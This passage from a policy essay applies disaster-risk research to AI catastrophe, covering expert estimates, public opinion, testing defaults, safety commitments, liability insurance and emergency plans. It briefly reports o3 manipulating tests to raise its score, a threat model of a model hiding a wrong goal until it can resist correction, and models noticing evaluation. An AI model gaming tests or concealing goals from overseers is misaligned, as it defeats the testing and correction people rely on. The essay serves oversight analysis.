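A threshold of concern can't explain why someone who puts the risk at 10% does little about it, because that person doesn't treat the risk as zero. Even if everyone thought of Hubinger's estimate as 1% a year, a threshold wouldn't explain much, since few of Robinson and Botzen's homeowners ignored a flood risk of that size. A threshold also doesn't explain why some officials reject the warnings outright. When President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September 2026, he was disputing the evidence, not treating a small risk as zero.

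Most Americans don't treat the risk as zero either. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 11% were not concerned at all. But answers depend heavily on the wording. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which both experts and the public considered an AI catastrophe unlikely.

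A threshold below which people ignore a risk could still matter for those who have heard only that AI risk is remote. About a fifth of Robinson and Botzen's homeowners would pay nothing at a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the superforecasters' estimate comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. So although an AI catastrophe is improbable on most estimates, the best-known explanation for ignoring improbable catastrophes applies to only a minority of people.

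Researchers could test this by giving officials the same expert's estimate as either 1% a year or 10% over ten years. An official who ignores risks below a threshold between those figures should take the ten-year figure more seriously, while one who thinks the expert is wrong should dismiss the estimate in either form.

### Is there too little protection?

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend too little, using the same methods American agencies use to judge road safety and pollution rules. They consider a ten-year package of federal measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and expect the package to cost less than $400 billion. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and research on AI safety and governance.

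The calculation assumes that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Because the world has fewer than nine billion people, each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in one. The package would therefore lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an average of 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.

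The Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving one life through small reductions in risk is $7 million. At that value the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays the whole cost at once but gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit at 7% a year:

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion.

The benefit is well above the $400 billion cost, even though the calculation excludes foreign lives. This result doesn't depend on valuing people who haven't been born, since about 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans alive in 2025. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

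The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is their estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that match everything we know about our own, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is an opinion, though a modest one. If the true figure were one in 2,000, the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would fail their cautious test.

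The package is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of an itemised total of about $320 billion, so the result doesn't show that AI measures would pass on their own. By the same cautious method, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. The money would have to remove about 3% of the risk if the superforecasters are right that it is about 0.05% this decade, and about one part in 6,500 if Hubinger is right. For spending on this scale, the dispute over probabilities hardly matters, provided the research does some good.

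Actual spending is harder to establish because companies don't usually report safety research separately. Shulman and Thornley's allowance comes to $1 billion a year. They mention a $20 million National Science Foundation grant programme in 2023, which is 2% of one year's allowance. Anthropic moved about 100 technical employees to alignment and similar projects. If each costs $1 million a year, that adds $100 million, about a tenth of the allowance. Investors are betting hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, according to an article in Resources. These figures suggest that safety gets a small share of the money, but they leave out most of what the largest companies spend.

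Governments have also done more about AI risk than claims of neglect imply. State laws such as California's transparency act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act already require safety frameworks and incident reports. A student columnist in The Progressive objects that these laws prepare nobody for an emergency. Companies in California have 15 days to report a catastrophe, and the student says no government body then has the power to act. The student wants legal authority, set up in advance, to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins.

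The European Union went further with its AI Act, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act applies the term "high-risk" mostly to uses such as hiring or medical devices, and separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, so the delay is less of a retreat on catastrophic risk than it sounds.

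International agreements have been weaker. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

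After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks.

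Trump's position changed quickly. In March 2026 his administration urged Congress to override state laws on AI safety. Three weeks after the "hoax" remark, which the Associated Press reported on 14 September, he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

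Most of these steps are easy to take. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time, and a dialogue commits nobody to a limit. The steps may still be very useful if they make larger ones possible, as a flood map makes a building code possible, but they do not yet provide much protection.

The claim of underinvestment is therefore well supported for cheap measures such as research, monitoring and emergency powers, which pass the cost–loss rule at almost any probability that experts take seriously. It is unproven for expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley accept that, on their cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone. Slowing AI development for years might cost that much or more.

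Funders could help settle whether AI safety research is underfunded by publishing the proposals they turn down. If they reject promising projects for lack of money, spending is too low. If money is available but nobody knows what to try, spending is low because ideas are scarce, and correcting for human bias won't change that.

### Is bias the reason?

If governments and companies do protect too little against AI catastrophe, the cause could be short horizons, inertia and the other mechanisms from disaster research. It could also be reasoned disagreement, commercial interest, rivalry between states, or a public that worries about AI but cares more about other things.

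Disagreement about AI risk looks more like a scientific dispute than like an uninsured homeowner's indifference to risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, the two were incompatible in 82% of the pairs.

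They then traced each conflict back to where the arguments first diverged. About 40% of these root disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects powerful AI to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep up with it, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that an existential mistake leaves no second chance.

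An official who finds LeCun more convincing may be wrong without being biased. But podcast guests are not officials, and people can give good arguments for beliefs they hold for bad reasons. Koçak and colleagues say they studied what people argued, which may differ from how those people reached their opinions. Someone who owns shares in an AI company could make the same arguments for optimism as someone who owns none.

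Many people suspect commercial interest. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions decide policy when the public doesn't consider an issue important, and they expect the technology lobby and its new campaign funds to fill that gap. But commercial interest can also lead companies to seek rules. The article in Resources notes that AI companies have asked for federal intervention for years, partly because they need it to deliver the returns that investors expect. It argues that without federal rules no single company has an incentive to slow down. This is the problem of interdependent security, and a company can face it without having any of the biases on Meyer and Kunreuther's list.

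Rivalry between countries has the same structure, and Trump made this explicit in his condition about China. American states give this explanation some support. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, while Congress has not. State legislators deal with the same companies as Congress, but they don't have to worry about an arms race. Party could also explain the difference, because Democrats govern all three states.

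*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 Americans in which 64% held that view and 8% thought development was too slow. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. 30% would stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% would slow it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing to stopping.

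These opinions don't decide many votes. In a July poll of voters by the news company Puck (2026), 2% chose AI as the most important issue facing the country and another 2% put it second, while 45% put the cost of living first or second. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October survey in which 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy. The two results are compatible because many voters consider AI important but few rank it in their top two. Puck's respondents could choose only two issues, while those in the October survey evidently named as many as they liked.

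Politicians seem to know this. In Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, close to Puck's 4%. Legislators underestimate how much voters value disaster preparedness, but their staff don't appear to underestimate how much voters prioritise AI.

People worry about AI but give it low priority, which only partly resembles the flood problem. SmarterArticles contrasts the 53% who think AI will probably destroy humanity with the 85% of chatbot users in the same survey who consider chatbots at least somewhat helpful. Kunreuther and Slovic's "finite reservoir of concern" might explain why a worried public focuses on grocery prices. But a homeowner who fears a flood can buy insurance, while a citizen who fears AI can't buy comparable protection and wouldn't make anyone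 safer by giving up a chatbot.

Voting offers little more, because a voter can't choose a safer AI policy if neither candidate seems to offer one. Labow reports that 39% of Americans trust neither party to do a good job on AI, and the Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party's AI policies.

People do act on AI when they have an opportunity. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and according to Resources, local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of such projects. Residents can attend a planning meeting and win. They mostly object to local changes that bring no local benefits, so their opposition isn't evidence that people will make sacrifices to prevent extinction. But it does suggest that people are passive about larger risks partly because they lack opportunities to act.

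Political identity further complicates the explanation. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares surveys from 2023 with current ones, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Myopia or a threshold of concern should affect both sides about equally, so neither explains why a gap opened. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements over forecasts could harden into conflicts of identity, and these figures look like an early stage of that. Alternatively, liberals may trust the present administration less to keep AI safe.

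The explanations differ most clearly in what should lead to more protection:

| If the main obstacle is | Protection should increase after |
|---|---|
| Short horizons or inertia | a rule makes precautions automatic, even if nobody's beliefs change |
| Reasoned disagreement | new evidence on a disputed step, such as whether people can contain very capable models |
| Commercial interest | developers have to pay for the harm they cause |
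| Rivalry between states | China and the United States can verify each other's restraint |
| Low public priority | AI matters more to voters, even if they think the risk is no greater |

The autumn of 2026 was a poor test because several things changed at once. Between Trump's "hoax" remark and his acceptance of guardrails, insiders gave new warnings, Anthropic disclosed more incidents, the midterm campaign ended and the two governments were in talks. A quiet year would be a better test. If governments drop their new precautions while the warnings remain unanswered, they will resemble owners who cancel their flood insurance after two dry years. If they keep the precautions, amnesia is not the main problem.

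Fear of blame and interdependence are the mechanisms with direct support in AI. Caviola's team measured fear of blame among AI researchers, while interdependence isn't a bias. Myopia, inertia and optimism are plausible in any organisation, but nobody has isolated their effect on decisions about AI. Disaster research can therefore explain part of why warnings about AI go unheeded, but probably not the largest part.

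### How AI differs from a flood

There is no record of past losses from AI catastrophe, so Shulman and Thornley have to rely on expert estimates, trends in computing power and examples of systems that pursued the wrong goal. They can justify their pandemic measures from history alone. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Reducing the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

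Because there is no record of past AI catastrophes, doubting warnings about them is more reasonable than doubting a flood map. People who judge by experience therefore also have no reason for concern, particularly if they find AI useful every day.

Frontier AI developers profit from the hazard they create, whereas nobody makes money from a hurricane or lobbies to defend one. The developers also decide how large the risk is and hold most of the information about it. This weakens any explanation based on the general public's biases, because a few companies and the governments that could restrain them make the decisions that matter.

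It also creates a problem even if the average developer is unbiased. Shulman and Thornley note that the developers who go ahead tend to be those who most underestimate the danger, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose the true chance that releasing a system causes a disaster is 5%, and five developers estimate it independently. Each is equally likely to arrive at 1%, 5% or 9%, so their estimates are right on average. If a developer releases the system only when its own estimate is 1%, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%. Correcting general optimism would not remove the problem, because differences between the developers' estimates are enough to cause it.

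Protection against a flood costs a premium or some building work. Protection against AI may mean doing without benefits, as it does for the owner who leaves a riverbank unbuilt, and those benefits could include lives. The cost–loss rule still applies, with deaths on both sides. Suppose that delaying AI by a year postpones medical advances that would have saved 100,000 Americans. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions a global catastrophe would kill at least 183 million Americans, so the delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk by more than

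100,000 / 183 million ≈ 0.055 percentage points.

Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% might expect a well-used year of delay to reduce the risk by many times the amount needed to justify it. On the superforecasters' figures, the entire risk over a decade is smaller than that amount. Both are following the same rule, so the one who refuses to delay can't fairly be compared to a homeowner who never looked at the flood map. An estimate of the lives that faster progress would save is as speculative as an estimate of the risk, so each side can easily choose numbers that suit it.

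Insurance and disaster relief work because a flood spares some households, which can pay to help those it ruins. A catastrophe that kills most of humanity leaves few people to pay, so only prevention is of much use. Prevention would benefit people in every country. Americans are about 3.7% of a world population of nine billion, so a US government that counts only its own citizens ignores more than 96% of the deaths it could prevent. Each country can correctly calculate its own benefit and still spend too little for the world as a whole. This is a familiar problem with public goods, and it resembles climate policy more than flood insurance. The article in Resources also makes the comparison with climate, but adds that the gravest AI risks may be only a few years away, which gives today's officials less excuse to leave them to a successor.

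Societies have mostly learned about disasters by suffering them. Congress, for example, made flood insurance compulsory after disastrous floods. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction. LeCun responds that AI will improve gradually, so smaller failures will come first and people will learn from them. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence for this view, since extra testing and security followed them.

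Shulman and Thornley describe how a system with the wrong goal might have reason to behave well in training and hide that goal until AI systems together were strong enough to resist correction. A long run of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety, much as 24 safe launches were weak evidence that the space shuttle's seals were sound. Evidence from inside the models would be more informative, for instance if researchers could detect a hidden goal they had deliberately planted in a system.

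These differences make the uninsured homeowner a poor model for AI. TEPCO is a better one because it knew more about the danger than the outsiders its plant could harm, and it asked for more study instead of acting. The findings from disaster research that apply to AI are mostly about institutional problems, such as incentives to keep quiet, short terms of office and harm to people who have no say. The findings about household insurance apply less well.

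Comparing AI with engineered pandemics would help show which differences matter. Like AI, engineered pandemics have no history of global loss and could kill people in every country, but no large industry profits from making pathogens more dangerous. If commercial interest explains weak protection against AI, we would expect governments to protect people much better against engineered pathogens. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the United States seriously underspends on preventing both, and on preventing nuclear war. If they are right, governments neglect unprecedented catastrophes even when no large industry profits from the hazard, which is the best evidence that something like the disaster explanation applies to AI.

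## Applying the remedies to AI

A homeowner who buys flood insurance makes the decision, pays the premium and gets the benefit. With AI, these roles fall to different people. Executives decide when to release a model, and investors lose money if a delay costs sales. Legislators can set rules for every developer. The public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe but has the least control over the models. Most evidence on remedies comes from households, so it applies least well to the people who make the important decisions about AI.

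| Remedy | Measured effect in disasters | Nearest version for AI | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the risk over more years | In games, 6–15 percentage points more people bought insurance | A ten-year risk estimate for officials or company directors | Experts and campaigners |
| Protection by default | Take-up of FloodReady, a cheap add-on, rose from 12% to 32% | No release until a reviewer accepts the safety evidence | Legislators or company boards |
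| Multi-year contracts | In a game, over five times as many players chose two-period cover as one-period cover | Safety commitments that are costly to break | Developers, and whoever enforces the commitments |
| Compulsory insurance | 43% of properties have cover where many owners must buy it, against 2% elsewhere | Compulsory liability insurance for developers | Legislators |
| Grants | Fortified construction cut insurance claims by 55–74%, though many owners built without grants | Public money for safety research and testing | Legislators |
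| Emergency planning | No comparable estimate | Agreed triggers, legal powers and drills | Governments and developers |

The disaster results can't be used to rank the remedies, because some measure purchases and others measure damage. Of the AI versions in the table, researchers have so far tested only messages, and they have mostly measured the effect on opinions.

### Auditing one decision

Kunreuther and Meyer recommend what they call a behavioural risk audit. They assume that people will remain short-sighted, forgetful and optimistic, so a good policy has to work despite these habits. The auditor first names the hazard and the people who face it, then predicts how each of the six biases would appear in that setting. The auditor then works out what each bias would leave undone and finds a remedy for it. Finally, the auditor decides which remedies to adopt first, given their cost and how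 well they work together.

The 2020 primer works through a flood example but reports no trial of the audit, so the application to AI below is only an illustration. The decision in this example is whether a frontier developer should delay a release by four weeks for further testing.

Developers face this choice. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, complained that it had little time to examine OpenAI's o3 before its April 2025 release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought more testing might have revealed greater abilities, and it had already seen o3 manipulate tests to raise its score. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

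| Bias | How it might appear | What it could lead to | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Executives think mainly about this quarter's sales | Nobody starts a test that takes months | Start long tests while the model is still in training |
| Amnesia | Staff stop thinking about past break-ins after several quiet releases | Managers drop the checks they added afterwards | Require a published reason for removing a check |
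| Optimism | The team thinks its own model is safer than its rivals' | Managers assume that outside warnings concern other companies | Get outsiders' risk estimates before the team gives its own |
| Inertia | The launch date stands unless someone moves it | The company releases the model with tests unfinished | Make an unfinished test postpone the launch automatically |
| Simplification | Managers look only at average scores | A rare but dangerous behaviour gets through | Describe the worst failure and the harm it could have done |
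| Herding | The company tests for as long as its rivals do | Every company tests too briefly | Agree on a minimum testing period |

Automatic postponement would probably come first. It takes almost no effort to adopt, and it works even if managers remain optimistic. A common testing period would take much longer to arrange, since rivals would have to agree and antitrust law might stop them from discussing it.

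Anyone could easily fill in a table like this for almost any decision, so each entry is a guess until somebody checks it. A company could check for optimism by recording how many serious faults its staff expect in each model and comparing that with how many turn up.

Such an audit would help when correcting managers' optimism would change their decision. Suppose delaying a release for further testing would cost the developer $200 million in sales. Releasing on time carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $30 billion, and the testing would halve that chance. Waiting would therefore reduce its expected accident losses by $300 million, so it should wait. Managers who wrongly think the chance is 1% would expect a reduction of only $150 million, so they would release the model on time.

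Now suppose the accident would cost the developer $4 billion and outsiders $20 billion. Waiting saves the developer only $40 million, which is $160 million less than the delay costs. It also saves outsiders $200 million, so the delay is worthwhile overall, but even an unbiased developer would refuse it. A government could make the developer pay for harm to outsiders, or could pay it slightly more than $160 million to wait. Such a payment would resemble a grant for a stronger roof, except that developers would have a reason to exaggerate the cost of waiting.

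### Release as the default

A developer can plan to release a model on a set date unless somebody objects. Under the opposite rule, it can't release the model until a reviewer accepts a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. The difference matters most when testers run out of time, because the first rule lets the developer release the model anyway.

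American state laws leave release as the default. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer writes the framework itself and doesn't need anyone to approve a release. The federal government has sometimes objected by other means. The Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. (CSIS is a Washington think tank.)

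China is closer to the second rule. Companies that offer the public an AI service capable of swaying opinion must register the model and pass a security assessment before release, and they can't waive the assessment themselves. But the assessment mostly concerns content. Providers have to show that a model upholds socialist values, avoids discrimination and is reliable, which doesn't establish that nobody could use it to make a biological weapon.

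The European Union is somewhere in between. Companies that sign its code of practice agree to write and set up their own safety frameworks before they put a model on the market. Those that don't sign must show another way that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

Defaults work on homeowners largely because many of them don't care enough to change a $35 item on a bill. A developer that loses $200 million by waiting will override the default if it can, so for AI the important question is who can override it. Anthropic's rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is a default for a developer with a lot to lose by waiting, but Anthropic can cancel it at any time.

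An approval rule also delays models that would have caused no harm. With the figures above, delaying 100 releases by four weeks costs developers $20 billion and prevents, on average, one accident that would have cost $24 billion in all. If the chance of an accident were 1% instead of 2%, the same delays would avert only $12 billion in losses. A sensible rule would therefore require approval only for models whose abilities make a very costly accident plausible.

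The reviewer's incentives also matter a great deal. After the L'Aquila convictions, Italian officials had reason to raise an alarm at almost any probability. A reviewer whose name is on every approval might likewise refuse too often to avoid blame, while one who depends on the developer for future work might approve too easily.

Neither rule would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet released the model involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Models may also notice that they are being tested, which makes a check just before release less informative. Apollo Research's business is testing models, and it later became one of OpenAI's outside assessors, so it benefits if companies accept this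 argument. The timing of the break-in still supports the argument. An approval rule would have to cover internal use as well as public release.

### Making commitments last

A safety commitment needs a penalty for breaking it, like the cancellation fee on a multi-year insurance contract, because a developer that gains more than it loses by breaking a promise has little reason to keep it.

The best-known commitments are frontier safety policies, in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. These policies began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to follow the ones they publish. The law caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through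 Liability and Insurance*). A company that gains $200 million by releasing a model four weeks early could easily afford the penalty. Lawsuits, bad publicity and the loss of staff may deter it more.

The record of voluntary promises is mixed. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received that share.

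Anthropic has so far kept Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's staff had begun work with employee-like access and would publish their findings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can make them remove certain sensitive details from a report but can't veto their conclusions.

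OpenAI's version is weaker than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the company's choice of four assessors but argues that its agreements with them fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz hopes this is a first stage, and OpenAI calls it a "first phase", so it is too early to count the pledge as broken.

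Evaluators who can't stop a release may still change a developer's decision by making a broken promise harder to hide. Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by breaking a promise, but exposure would cost it $500 million in lost customers and staff. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected cost is $100 million, so breaking the promise is more profitable than keeping it. If evaluators raise the chance to 80%, the expected cost rises to $400 million and the developer does better by keeping its promise. This works only if customers, staff or governments would react to the news.

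Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, and that some of them have the kind of close social ties to people at AI companies that would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has there. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

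METR itself disclosed the social ties and that it shares a building with some AI company staff. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's earlier work also had some effect. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk of letting models automate AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise its published report afterwards. If Anthropic expelled the evaluators, outsiders would learn that something had gone wrong. Still, Gyges is right that METR can only report. A law guaranteeing access would prevent the company from ending it, and investors could make the commitment harder to break by writing it into their funding terms.

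### The case for compulsory insurance

Trout argues that a well-designed insurance requirement could make frontier developers more careful. His employer sells AI insurance and could gain from such a requirement, though it did not fund the paper.

Trout begins with why developers take too little care. He points to the race for market share, overconfidence, short management terms and the industry's shared reputation. A terrible accident at one company would damage every company's reputation, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did in American nuclear power, but each company bears only part of that damage. He finds little evidence that the largest developers are too poor to pay for the damage they might do.

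Insurance can make customers more careless because the insurer pays for their accidents, a problem called moral hazard. But this also gives the insurer a reason to prevent accidents. It can inspect customers, charge careless ones more, refuse to cover dangerous practices and fund safety research. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

Insurers also have some advantages in thinking about rare disasters, because estimating them is part of the job and regulators check the results. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. A premium also turns a disaster that may be years away into a bill due this year, which should help when decision-makers focus on the short term.

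Trout thinks the type of insurer matters a lot. Specialists and mutual insurers, which are owned by their customers, have the best record of preventing losses. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and later linked it to a mutual insurer. Operators have to belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspections affect their premiums. But a specialist company was already insuring nuclear plants when the accident happened, so even a specialist insurer doesn't guarantee safety.

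Trout therefore concludes that a broad insurance requirement would do little good. If many companies had to buy about $100 million of general AI cover, insurers would exclude the worst disasters wherever the rules allowed it. The biggest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the firms they insure, so no outsider would inspect those developers.

Trout proposes instead that only the few developers at the frontier should have to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and insurers owned by the developers themselves (captives) would not count. Insurers told him that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout. He expects that nobody would voluntarily sell cover beyond about $500 million. The government would therefore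 encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint insurer if the developers didn't.

At the same prices, a developer would pay $120–200 million a year for $2 billion of cover. The $80 million difference between the cheapest and most expensive policies would give developers a real incentive to be careful, provided the insurer could tell which ones were.

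### Why insurers may fail

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell. They point to more than 20 years of cyber insurance, which they think did little to reduce companies' exposure to attack. Most victims did not have to report attacks, so insurers lacked data on how common or costly they were. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware claims surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

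Cyber insurers usually assess customers by questionnaire and then set premiums mainly by revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security may pay no less. Insurers also often don't know which precautions work, partly because the lawyers who oversee investigations of breaches may not want the findings on record in case somebody sues. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same problems, and to help developers avoid liability without making their models safer.

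Losses from a large AI accident could also exceed any insurer's capital. Many businesses depend on the same few models, so one failure could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout estimates that commercial insurance could cover at most about $20 billion. His proposed $2 billion would cover a tenth of the $20 billion harm to outsiders in the earlier example, and no policy can compensate for extinction.

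Trout accepts that pricing would be difficult but replies that a government agency would lack the same data. An insurer can require particular safeguards without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk. Even a crude premium based on how widely a company uses its models would discourage it from expanding too fast. He reviewed how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, pandemics, terrorism and cyber attacks, and found that they handle known dangers fairly well even when they can't measure them precisely, but do badly with dangers nobody has thought of, such as terrorism before September 2001.

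The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence comes mostly from insurers that compete for thousands of customers and don't want to annoy them with inspections. A single insurer with five or six customers could inspect each one closely, as nuclear insurers do. That answers the objection about questionnaires, but not the one about missing data. Wolff (2026) says in an interview, *Managing AI Risks*, that insurance should work well for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to study and whose owners have to report them to an insurer. AI catastrophes provide little or no such data.

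### What insurers sell in 2026

Insurers are moving away from AI risk. In January a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers released three clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, explains that the broadest clause removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a business's general liability policy. By April, Chubb, AIG, Travelers and two other large insurers had applied to use these clauses or their own versions. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year.

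In July it was not yet clear how many businesses would lose cover, because many policies had not come up for renewal. Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), so insurers and customers can dispute whether a claim is covered. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the head of the insurance broker Marsh warning that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers have a financial interest here because they are paid to arrange cover, but customers who don't know what their policies include have the same complaint.

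Some specialist insurers do sell AI insurance. CSIS reports that their policies usually pay no more than $25–50 million, so Trout's $2 billion would be 40 to 80 times that limit. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage. Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds.

These policies mostly concern lawsuits and everyday mistakes, and many of the exclusions affect businesses that merely use AI, so they are weak evidence of what insurers think about catastrophe. They do show that the market won't produce Trout's arrangement without a law. CSIS proposes starting with a national database of AI incidents, which is the cheapest of its recommendations and would supply some of the missing data. Schwarcz and Wolff also favour mandatory reporting, and Trout wants better sharing of information, so both supporters and critics of AI insurance could accept such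 a database.

### Emergency plans

A government that waits for a crisis has to decide who is in charge while the damage is spreading. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) made ten recommendations for avoiding this in the United States, including a hotline staffed by experts, inspectors inside AI companies, a dedicated response unit, regular drills, and triggers agreed in advance for putting a plan into action. The evaluators now at Anthropic resemble the proposed inspectors, except that the company, not the government, brought them in.

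China has gone further on paper. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and separate guidelines cover how AI companies should prepare for, detect, handle and recover from an incident. Zhang and colleagues think preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped. They want every frontier developer in China to have a safety policy in which a dangerous test result automatically leads to stronger precautions. They compare such policies to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes.

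Such a plan needs an observable trigger. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Neither deadline helps if nobody notices the incident. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 break-in until August, so a plan also needs continuous monitoring.

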